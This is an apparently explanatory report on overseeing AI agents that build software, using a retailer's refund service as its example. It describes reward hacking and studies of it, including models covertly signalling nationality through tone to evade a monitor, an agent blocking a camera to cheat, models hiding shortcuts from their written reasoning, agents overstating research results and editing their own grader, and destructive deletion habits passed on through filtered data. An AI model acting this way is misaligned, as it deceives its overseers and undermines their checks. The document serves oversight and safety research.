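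Some of the shortfall arises because selecting answers with high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. If an approval score is the true value plus random noise, and the two vary equally, then an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Under this model, a higher-scoring answer is still better on average, though by less than the difference in scores. Approval fell in the experiments, so the errors must have been worse than random noise, such as faults that appear only in unusual answers.

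Larger approval models and more comparisons delayed the decline in true approval. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the approval models did little better than chance. Making the language model larger had little effect on where true approval peaked. The KL penalty did no more for true approval than stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also used a model in place of human raters, and its judgements were perfectly consistent, so the curve is better evidence that true approval rises and then falls than of where it would peak with human raters.

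Developers cannot avoid the problem by leaving out the approval model. Some methods train a language model directly on comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods.

Recent work has linked the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of human data. Aouad and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of training, that the possible gain in true approval grows roughly with the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They then tested the formula using a large approval model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. They trained smaller approval models on up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

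Extra data therefore brings small returns. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, from 6.9 to 13.8, and raises the achievable gain by about 41%. The KL budget should grow just as slowly, since a larger one risks overoptimisation, though setting it too low forgoes some of the gain the data makes possible.

The comparisons also have to be relevant to the request. If the retailer has 10,000 comparisons and only 200 involve missing receipts, the natural logarithms are 9.2 and 5.3. The formula does not distinguish between types of request, but the same reasoning suggests that a budget suited to ordinary refunds is too large for customers without receipts. The retailer could collect more comparisons involving missing receipts, or let the service do less on its own in those cases.

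Aouad and colleagues summarise other recent studies, whose findings are mixed. Marklund and colleagues (2026) showed in a theoretical model that an agent optimising for outcomes will probably bring about a disastrous one if it has very many to choose from. Methods that combine several approval models, or mark down uncertain answers, reduce the damage from overoptimisation.

For the retailer, overoptimisation can begin before any training. A builder that generates 1,000 designs for the refund service and keeps the one with the highest approval score is using best-of-n sampling. The engineer can guard against overoptimisation by having people rate the top-scoring designs from the first 10, 100 and 1,000, without knowing which is which. If people rate the winner from 1,000 no higher than the winner from 100, the extra search has only found designs that the approval model overrates. An AI company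 can run the same test on versions of a builder saved during training, and release the one that people rate highest.

### Rewarding a step before its results are known

An AI builder works in many steps, and an early step can make later work look better than it is. For example, if the builder writes easy tests, almost any service will pass them. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking because it credits each step for the rewards that follow.

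Suppose that raters score the builder's tests from 0 to 1 and the builder then earns a second reward for passing them.

| | Raters' score for the tests | Reward for passing them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Easy tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning goes by the total, so the builder learns to write easy tests even though the raters prefer thorough ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to go by the first column when training the builder to write tests. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". The optimisation is short-sighted because the reward for passing the tests never feeds back into how the builder writes them. The approval is far-sighted because the raters try to forecast how useful the tests will be later:

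reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's forecast of the step's later worth

The builder can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. She doesn't have to recognize the easy tests as a trick, as long as she has no particular reason to rate easy tests highly.

The Google DeepMind team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a small Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI rater checked whether each test was correct but ignored whether the tests covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. It received high reward, but its code did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. The researchers repeated each kind of training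 ten times. They had instructed the model to start as a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

In the second setting, the model judged invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the application based on the rewritten text alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

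Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without knowing the applicant's nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality covertly through its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with doubt. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

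The third setting was a simple grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the released results for a version trained with a neural network. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning. With MONA, it never cheated, and it did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time.

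These results depend on approval that does not take outcomes into account. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the quality of the copy's decision as the approval for the rewritten text. The trained model soon learned to pass the nationality to the copy through its tone. An engineer who rates the builder's tests by running the service and looking at its score would undo the benefit in the same way. She should rate the tests before she sees any results, but she can still use the results to reject a finished service.

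MONA can limit performance because it prevents a system from learning any strategy that nobody understands, including excellent ones as well as harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Experts took the move for a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant, so no overseer would have rated it highly in advance. A refund service has little need for such strategies, but the loss may be large in AI research, where people value agents for original ideas.

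MONA also does not discourage tricks that fit within one step. The model in the first setting could still have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and a model could still use flattery in a single reply. Developers therefore need steps small enough for people to judge. For a builder, writing the tests is a reasonable step, but building the refund service is far too large.

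In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They thought better monitoring would be enough until agents became more capable, except where even rare hidden failures were unacceptable. Agents now lead a good part of the work at some laboratories, so the exception covers more cases than it did then.

Heath's follow-up tested how MONA gets its approval signal, the part that a real company would find hardest. The original grid game calculated approval from a policy already known to be good, which no retailer has. Heath instead used simple approval models trained on examples of good and bad play. The best agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails has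 few chances to cheat, so this is weak evidence that MONA stays safe with a learned approval model. The results do show that the approval model's quality can determine whether the method is useful.

### When shortcuts become a habit

In Vaid's experiments, agents picked up cheating from what they read, and starting again with fresh agents helped. But training changes the model itself, so every fresh copy has any habit learned in training. If an AI company's training rewards a builder for fitting its code to faulty tests, the retailer cannot fix the problem by opening a new conversation.

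The habit may also spread to other kinds of misconduct. Heath cites work by Denison and colleagues (2024) in which language models went from flattering users to subtler ways of tampering with their own rewards. Similarly, a builder that tolerated easy tests in training could later alter logs or send the head of customer service a misleading report.

Ordinary safety training does not reliably prevent this. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that such training can reduce or worsen harmful behaviour during reinforcement learning, depending on the design of the training environment. A company therefore has to examine the practice tasks, as Anthropic did during its freeze in April.

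One counterintuitive remedy is "inoculation prompting". During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as telling the builder to pass the tests by any means, and then removes it before release. A builder that cheats during training is following instructions, so training does less to teach it to cheat unasked. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes other research in which this reduced reward hacking, and research in which it stopped a narrow fault from turning into broad misconduct. According to the post, however, it is hard to predict which instruction will work best, and longer training weakened the effect in some cases.

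Inoculation limits what a model learns from a faulty task but does not fix the task. A builder that stays honest because of inoculation may still have spent thousands of practice rounds getting better at finding loopholes. Once someone has found the fault, repairing the tests is better than relying on inoculation.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people can read it for signs of cheating. Developers may be tempted to penalise a model for reasoning about a shortcut. Google estimated the effect of such pressure by analysing an existing training run in which the training signal reached the written reasoning.

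Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

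Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number rose in proportion to the signs of them in its solutions. It would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and left 11 unmentioned. By the end it would have taken 126, mentioning 80 and leaving 46 unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while a count of suspicious words would have shown a great improvement.

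In a comparable run where the signal could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and was not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

Leaving the reasoning alone does not guarantee that it is honest. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model was already inclined not to mention nationality, and that training on the outcome built on that inclination.

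An AI company training a builder should therefore base its penalties on the code and tests, and keep the builder's reasoning out of the reward calculation, including any approval model. If raters see the reasoning next to the work, they will prefer the version that sounds conscientious, and the builder will learn to sound that way. The raters should see only the work, while a separate team reads the reasoning and uses what it finds to fix the practice tasks.

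The retailer sees none of this training, but it can ask the supplier whether any reward depended on the builder's reasoning. It can also run a small check. The engineer gives the builder 50 tasks that each contain a faulty test, then reads the finished code for shortcuts before she reads the reasoning. If the code contains ten shortcuts and the reasoning mentions only four, she can roughly estimate how many she would miss by reading the reasoning alone.

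## Testing a new service before it is used

After two weeks, the builder reports that the refund service is finished and passes every test. The retailer should then begin an acceptance procedure, a series of checks that a service must pass before it decides real requests on its own. The early checks require few resources and harm nobody. The later ones expose customers to the service, so the retailer should start each one only after the previous checks have gone well.

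| Step | What the retailer does | A fault this might find |
|---|---|---|
| Check against the brief | An engineer takes each limit in the brief and tries to make the service break it | The service pays a claim for 201 pounds |
| Test the parts | The order search, fraud detector and reply writer each get cases with known answers | The order search cannot find customers with accented names |
| Test the whole | Complete requests go in, and staff judge the decisions that come out | Parts that work alone go wrong together |
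| Use unseen cases | The service decides 500 old requests that the builder never had | The service does well only on the practice cases |
| Release to a few customers | One request in twenty goes to the service, and staff check every decision | Customers dispute refusals in ways that no old request contains |
| Widen the release | The share rises in stages, with the old process ready to take over | People learn how to cheat the service and tell others |

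If the service fails a step, the builder repairs it and the retailer restarts testing from the first step, because repairing one part can break another.

Testing the parts separately makes faults easy to locate but misses faults in how the parts fit together. The brief forbids refusing a customer only because she has no receipt. Suppose the fraud detector gives claims without receipts a somewhat higher risk score, and another part refuses every claim with a high score. Each part passes its own tests, but together they refuse the customer with the broken kettle, even though no line of code contains the forbidden rule. Small errors also add up. If a request goes through five parts, each right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the service is right only about 95% of the time.

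The unseen requests become less useful as the builder learns about them. In the Anthropic project on weak supervision, agents worked out hidden answers from changes in their score alone. The retailer should therefore tell the builder what kind of fault it found without revealing the case, and replace the requests after a few rounds.

### Who should write the tests

Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that AI systems increasingly write the tests and check the code as well as producing it. At the retailer, the builder can write tests for the parts, which help it catch its own mistakes early. It should not write the final tests, even if it is honest. If it has misread "settle a request" as "reply to a request", it will build a service that replies to everyone within a minute and write a test that checks for a reply, which the service will pass.

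Support staff should choose the final test cases and the right answers, because they know how refunds go wrong. An engineer who did not direct the builder can turn these into a program. The manager who promised a launch date should not decide whether the service has passed.

Hiring outsiders makes the judgement more independent but can make leaks more likely. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that giving assessors more technical access can improve assurance but increases the risk of leaks, and that using in-house assessors reduces this risk but raises more doubts about independence. Even outside assessors may not be fully independent. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, got access to the raw reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when testing it. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications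 and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

### How far to trust a builder's report

Owen and Bye found that models asked for a new training technique also overstated their results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Sol's technique slowed training but seemed to achieve 35% of the gain from the human researchers' method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Comparing results after similar training times and excluding improvements that broke the task's rules reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

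Both models had repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true value. The retailer can remove this bias by having someone else run the chosen version again on new cases.

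The write-ups also described the new techniques in detail without making clear that the techniques had little effect or came from earlier work. The statements were not directly untrue, so a reader who checked each one could still have been misled. The study covers only one published technique and cannot show how often builders exaggerate in ordinary work. Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the published method in training and still did not match it.

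Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a different weakness. They gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two unpublished papers, one each. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra chip time to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

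The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to rented machines. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to strengthen their case. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught each error. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper rejected every draft and raised many of the objections the authors later made. But it listed the worst faults alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A builder might likewise report that the refund service turns away honest customers but list this as item 14 of 30 faults, so someone at the retailer has to decide which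 faults matter most.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions themselves. The agents also could not choose to submit nothing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They repeated one experiment using GPT-5.6 Sol with different software, and the model failed in much the same ways. They could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Owen and Bye's study.

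Agents do better when the task has a fixed score. When Prime Intellect had models try to train a small language model in fewer steps, Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, though without a fundamentally new method. Results were lower on a wider range of tasks: *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports that the best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score on 45 AI research tasks, as measured by hidden tests. The refund service involves both work that can be scored and work that requires judgement. Anyone can measure its speed again, but the builder's own report deserves the least weight on whether its refusals are fair.

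### What a clean test proves

Suppose the service decides 300 test requests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is:

(1 − p)^300

A service that fails 1% of the time has about a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of passing all 300 trials. If the retailer sees no failures in those trials, it can therefore be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

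The retailer handles 2,000 requests a day, so a 1% failure rate would mean 20 wrong decisions a day. If the AI company sells the same service to 50 retailers of this size, the service makes 100,000 decisions a day, and the clean test is still consistent with 1,000 errors a day.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Errors a day in 2,000 decisions | Errors a day in 100,000 decisions |
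|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 12 | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 | 10 |

A single failure in 500 trials raises the highest plausible rate from 0.6% to about 0.95%, and two failures raise it to about 1.3%. Before it sees the results, the retailer should decide how many failures it will accept, or it will be tempted to explain away the second failure.

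The calculation also requires the test requests to be a random sample of real ones. If the 300 requests are 30 cases, each reworded ten times, and the service handles every version of a case the same way, there are only 30 independent trials. The failure rate could then be almost 10%.

The limit is much looser for small groups. About 10 of 500 random requests will come from customers without receipts. Even if the service gets all 10 right, it could be failing up to 26% of these customers. The retailer needs about 300 cases without receipts to lower that limit to 1%, and it receives that many in eight days.

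Testing many versions weakens the evidence further. If the builder submits 20 versions that each fail 1% of the time, and their results are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one passes 300 trials without a failure. A version that passes therefore needs a second test on new requests.

Discarding test results can leave too little evidence for a conclusion. METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. According to R&D World, discarding some results removed the data for several of the longest tasks. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, and METR did not consider it robust. A retailer should decide in advance which trials count, and keep spare cases to replace any it discards.

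### From a few customers to all of them

Before the service affects anyone, the retailer can run it alongside its staff. Both decide each new request, but only the staff decision takes effect. This tests the service on current requests at no risk to customers, but it cannot show how customers would respond to it.

The retailer might then send 5% of requests, or 100 a day, to the service. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.6%, the highest rate still plausible after a test of 500 requests with no failures. In ten days, the service would make about 6 wrong decisions, compared with 120 if it had handled every request. If staff check all 1,000 decisions and find no failures, the highest plausible rate falls to 0.3%, and the retailer can send the service a larger share of requests. When there are too many decisions for staff to check, only the ones they check count as evidence.

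The retailer should choose these customers at random. Volunteers are likely to be patient and comfortable with technology, so the service may suit them better than it suits other people. A random 5% still includes only about two customers a day without receipts, so staff will need to collect more of those cases separately.

Some faults appear only over time or when many people use the service. A customer may not notice for weeks that a promised refund never arrived. A trick with a photograph of a cracked kettle may become common only once everyone who hears about it can use it. The retailer should therefore wait between stages of the release, keep the limit on payments, and agree beforehand what will stop the release, such as wrongly refusing even one customer who mentioned hardship.

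### When the fault is in the builder

Suppose the builder has a flaw that causes every service it makes to get one decision in 1,000 wrong. The retailer's test of 500 requests has only a 39% chance of catching an error, and if it does, it will probably catch just one. If 40 companies have each run a test of this size on services from the same builder and combine their results, they should find about 20 failures in 20,000 trials, and somebody could then notice that the failures have a common cause.

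The flaw also causes more wrong decisions than a fault in one service would. If each of the 40 services makes 2,000 decisions a day and gets two wrong, together they make 80 wrong decisions a day. Repairing only the retailer's service prevents two of these but leaves the other 78, and the next service the builder makes will have the same flaw.

The AI company should therefore test the builder itself, by having it make services from a range of briefs and having people test them. Each project counts as one trial, no matter how many decisions the service makes. If 20 trial projects all turn out well, the builder could still be producing faulty services in up to 14% of its projects. The company also needs a way for customers to report faults, since no single retailer can see a pattern across projects.

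### Habits that pass through harmless-looking data

Builders often produce training data for the services they make, and a model trained on such data can pick up habits unrelated to its content. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this "subliminal learning" in 2025. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded the 23% to 38% of outputs that weren't properly formatted numbers and trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. Computer code and written reasoning could also pass on a preference.

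The effect occurred only if the teacher and student were made from the same base model, or at least behaved very similarly. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Owls* that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a model from the Qwen family. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training on those numbers shifts a similar student in the same direction. A different model represents owls differently, so the same numbers do not have this effect.

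A model's habit can survive repeated copying. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls. From each copy, they then trained a chain of ten students, each using only numbers generated by the previous model. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal, while the original model never did. The first students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The preference may fade faster in other chains, because the researchers picked two of the three chains for having teachers that produced plenty of usable data.

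More serious habits can also pass from one model to another through training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student model on number sequences from a teacher model that cheated at computer chess. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested agents that could delete files and accounts. They trained a teacher model to delete things, had it write plans for safe tasks, and discarded every plan containing a word or tool linked to deletion. A student model trained on the remaining plans irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of test episodes, compared with 6.4% without that training. The style of the plans could explain some of the increase, but a student whose teacher had learned reversible actions from examples in the same format destroyed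 something in only 11.2% of episodes.

The effect varied greatly in a simpler test that recorded only the first action each agent chose. Three student models trained in the same way chose a destructive action 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of the time. Test results for one trained version are therefore a poor guide to how the next will behave, even if the builder trains both the same way. The student models mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything, which is another reason to put prohibitions in the service's instructions.

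Subliminal learning also has limits. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it appeared when they trained a small add-on to a model, a cheap and common method that a retailer might well use, but disappeared when they adjusted all of the model's internal weights. It also depended on the instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same general instructions as training, but in 12.9% when the researchers removed them. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9%.

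A test with the wrong instructions could therefore miss the habit. Vo and colleagues found that their tenth students never mentioned owls without the usual instructions, although the preference was still detectable in their internal activity. The retailer should test the refund service with the exact instructions it will use with customers, and then with several others.

Inspecting the training data is not enough to stop a trait from passing to a student model. Dang and colleagues had another AI model check the filtered plans for any hint of deletion. It removed one plan in 1,200, and the habit still passed to the students. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that accurate paraphrases could pass on a liking for dolphins, even when the original text contradicted that liking. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), earlier methods for detecting or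 preventing the effect require people to know which trait to look for. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a newer method that identifies traits from changes in the student's weights, without access to the training data.

If the builder invents cases to train the fraud detector, the retailer could reduce the risk, though not remove it, by choosing a detector from a different model family than the builder's. In the test by Dang and colleagues, passing data from a Llama model to a Qwen model raised the rate of destructive first actions by 9 percentage points, compared with 34 between copies of the same Llama model. Vo and colleagues also cite research in which ordinary text carried a trait between models with different designs.

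### Recording which model made what

Both Dang and colleagues and *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* recommend tracking where training data came from and testing the model that produced it. They do not measure how much such records help, but the records are cheap to keep, and someone investigating a fault will need them. Part of the record for the refund service might look like this:

| Part | Made by | Made from | Checked by |
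|---|---|---|---|
| Order search | Builder, version 7.2 | Code reused from the warranty service, written by version 6.9 | Engineer |
| Fraud detector | Builder, version 7.2 | A named base model, 4,000 real cases and 6,000 invented by version 7.2 | Fraud team, using real cases only |
| Final tests | Support staff | 500 old requests | A second engineer |

The record should also include the instructions each model received, any filters applied to its data, and the base models of the builder and the detector. If those base models match, staff know to test the detector for habits it might have learned from the invented cases.

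Suppose the AI company discovers in March that version 6.9 often failed to match customers to orders placed under a different surname. The retailer can see at once from the record that the refund service contains code from that version, even though version 7.2 built it. Without the record, the retailer might assume the service was unaffected, and customers who had changed their surname after marrying would keep being told that their orders did not exist.

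Even leading companies can leave one model's role in training another out of their public documents. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, from a prompt The Decoder describes as fairly underspecified. Kirgis and colleagues note that the models' 81-page safety document omits Sol's part in the training. A company building a service on Luna would not learn from that document that it should also look into faults found in Sol.

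The retailer's software should write the record automatically, where the builder cannot edit it, because a builder that leaves repeated runs out of a report could leave them out of a record too. The entries should also go back more than one step. In the experiment by Vo and colleagues, a one-step record for the tenth student would list only numbers written by the ninth, and someone looking for the source of the owls would have to follow the chain back to the first teacher.

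## Overseeing systems that improve themselves while in use

The retailer's tests apply to one version of the refund service, and the service may keep changing after release. It saves notes on past cases, the builder revises the service's code overnight, and monthly training adjusts the fraud detector. By summer, the service may behave quite differently from the version staff approved in January.

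### Four things that can change

*Stored notes and prompts* are text that the model reads before it acts. A prompt contains the model's standing instructions, and the system writes notes for its own later use. Anyone can read a new note, but its effect is hard to predict. For example, after a run of false claims, the service might note that customers without receipts are often dishonest. It may then refuse more of their claims, although nobody has changed a rule.

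*The agent's own code* is the software around the model. It controls what the model reads, which tools it can use and when it stops. Engineers can read changes to this code and test them in the usual way.

The model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can tell from a list of changed weights what the model will now do, so people have to rely mostly on tests.

*The evaluator* is the tests, graders or people that decide whether to keep a change. When the builder changes the service's notes, code or weights, the evaluator can compare the new version with the old one, but changing the evaluator changes what counts as better. Suppose staff judge that the service decides 91% of a set of old requests correctly. The builder then edits the scoring so that a refusal also counts as correct if the customer does not reply within a week. The score rises to 97%, but the service has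 not improved. From then on, the loop will favour versions that discourage customers from replying.

If the evaluator is fixed and out of the system's reach, a new version is kept only if it does better on a measure that people chose. People can also compare any two versions, however far apart. This limits how the system can change, but the measure may still be a poor one, and the system may gain abilities that nobody is testing. A fixed evaluator also goes out of date, for example when a manufacturer recalls a kettle. People then have to revise the evaluator outside the improvement loop and rescore the current and earlier versions.

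### A loop that rewrites its own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an early design for a self-improving program, could rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the rewrite would improve it. Such proofs are usually impractical, so later systems use tests instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) has coding agents rewrite their own code, tests each new agent on programming problems and keeps an archive of the results. Its designers used programming scores as a stand-in for the ability to improve an agent, because rewriting an agent is itself programming.

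Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the idea to agents that do AI research. Their system, AIDE², works as follows:

1. Run a research agent on a fixed set of tasks and record its grade.
2. Have a second agent read the earlier versions and their grades, and propose a rewrite of the best one.
3. Run the rewritten agent on the same tasks with the same budget.
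4. Grade its answers on data that it has not seen.
5. If the grade is the highest so far, make this version the new best. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Return to step 2.

The tasks involved training models, solving contest-style programming puzzles, and improving the code around other agents. An agent could see only a public score while it worked, and a hidden grade determined whether it was kept. The budget covered both the agent's own model use and the cost of running its solutions, so no version could win by spending more.

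The loop ran for eight days without human intervention. It proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Engineers at Weco AI, the company behind the study, had developed a research agent over two years that scored 0.749. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the loop.

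A good engineer might have made the same changes. The original agent nearly always built on its highest-scoring attempt. The final agent divided its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it tried improving the best attempt with a different strategy. It also read a short summary of its history instead of the whole record. On two benchmarks this made its prompts about 50 times shorter, which left more of the budget for new attempts.

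Before the loop started, people chose the tasks, the budgets, the rule for keeping a rewrite and the two language models. The models' weights never changed. In Drexler's terms, people provided guidance but did not participate. They could have taken a larger part with little effort by reading only the rewrites that the loop kept, about one a day.

Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether the agents gamed their scores. They had agents speed up small programs for graphics chips, measured each program's speed in isolation, and then put it into a real training run to see how much of the speedup remained. By this test, the original agent gamed the score in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32% and the human-built agent in 39%. The drop from the original agent to the final one is encouraging because the loop never selected against gaming. But 32% is still high, and the researchers could not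 tell which rewrites had caused the improvement.

The hidden scoring program for one task had a fault that made it crash on every test case if a single case failed. The final agent's rewritten code included a patch that prevented the crash. The patch repaired a real fault, but it also showed that an agent's code could affect how its own work was graded. Another agent might use the same access to hide failures. The repair could also raise the grade on that task without any improvement in the agent's research. It would be safer for the agent to report the fault, and for a person to repair the scoring program and grade every version again.

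The loop produced better research agents, but recursive improvement would also require those agents to be better at running the loop. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting an agent from partway through the run in charge of proposing rewrites. Over three runs of 50 steps, it reached an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-built agent was in charge. It seemed to reach that grade in about half as many steps, but the runs varied too much to be sure, and doing more runs would have been too expensive.

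Random variation in grades can harm the loop as well as the experiment. If a worse version gets a lucky grade, it replaces the better one, and every later rewrite builds on it. The developers also could not say which parts of the final agent improved performance and which were useless leftovers from earlier steps.

### Applying the loop to safety

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop to make models harder to trick into giving harmful answers. This loop changes the model's weights. In each round, attack programs look for prompts that get past the current model's safeguards. An automated researcher running on GPT-4o then tries different training methods and data to correct the weaknesses.

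A retrained model has to pass three checks to replace the current one. It must resist attacks better than the current model, and it must follow instructions and answer harmless requests about as well as the *original* model. If several candidates pass, the loop keeps the one with the largest safety gain. If none passes, it keeps the current model and stops.

Comparing each new version with the original model keeps small losses from adding up. If each version were allowed to be up to 2 points worse than the one before it at answering harmless requests, the model could be 20 points worse after ten rounds and still have passed every check. If each version is instead compared with the original, no version that passes can have a total measured loss of more than 2 points.

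Zheng and colleagues ran the loop on four models. The average success rate of one kind of attack not used in the training fell from 86% to 31%. The lowest rate among four leading comparison models was 57%. Each run stopped after one to three successful rounds because no further candidate passed.

The checks protected only the abilities they measured. One of the models, Ministral, fell from 71% to 66% on a set of graduate-level questions and from 73% to 70% on a broader knowledge test, neither of which was part of the loop's checks. These are single runs, so part of the difference may be chance. The retailer would face the same problem if it tested every update for speed and correct payments but never checked whether customers could understand the replies.

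Zheng and colleagues call their method recursive only in a bounded sense, because the search procedure and the evaluator stay the same and only the model changes. The improved model also doesn't take over the research. They suggest that a later version could revise its own rules for adjusting the training. That would make the loop more powerful, and make it even more important that the system can't alter the evaluator.

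### When gains lead to further gains

A loop can go on finding improvements for a long time without speeding up. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a mathematical model of when improvements in AI lead to further improvements strongly enough to accelerate. The model covers a whole research organisation, including its staff and computers. Its central quantity is:

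R = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and release to reach the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly research gets harder as it advances. If *a* is 2, χ is 0.8 and σ is 2, then R is 0.8.

In the simplest reading, R is the gain in the next development cycle per unit of gain in this one. Starting from a gain of 1, the later gains are:

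| | R = 0.8 | R = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First cycle | 1 | 1 |
| One cycle later | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Five cycles later | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Ten cycles later | 0.11 | 2.6 |
| All cycles together | 5 | No limit |

Feedback can contribute a lot even when R is below 1. When R = 0.8, the total gain is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 times the first gain, so feedback adds four times the first gain before it dies out.

This reading is accurate only when research moves fast compared with the length of a cycle. Otherwise, gains grow or fade more slowly than by a factor of R per cycle. With R at 1.1 and a half-year cycle, an extra gain would double in about 3.6 years at best. At the slow starting pace in Burtsev's scenarios, doubling would take about 87 years if nothing else changed. An organisation could therefore pass the threshold without anyone noticing.

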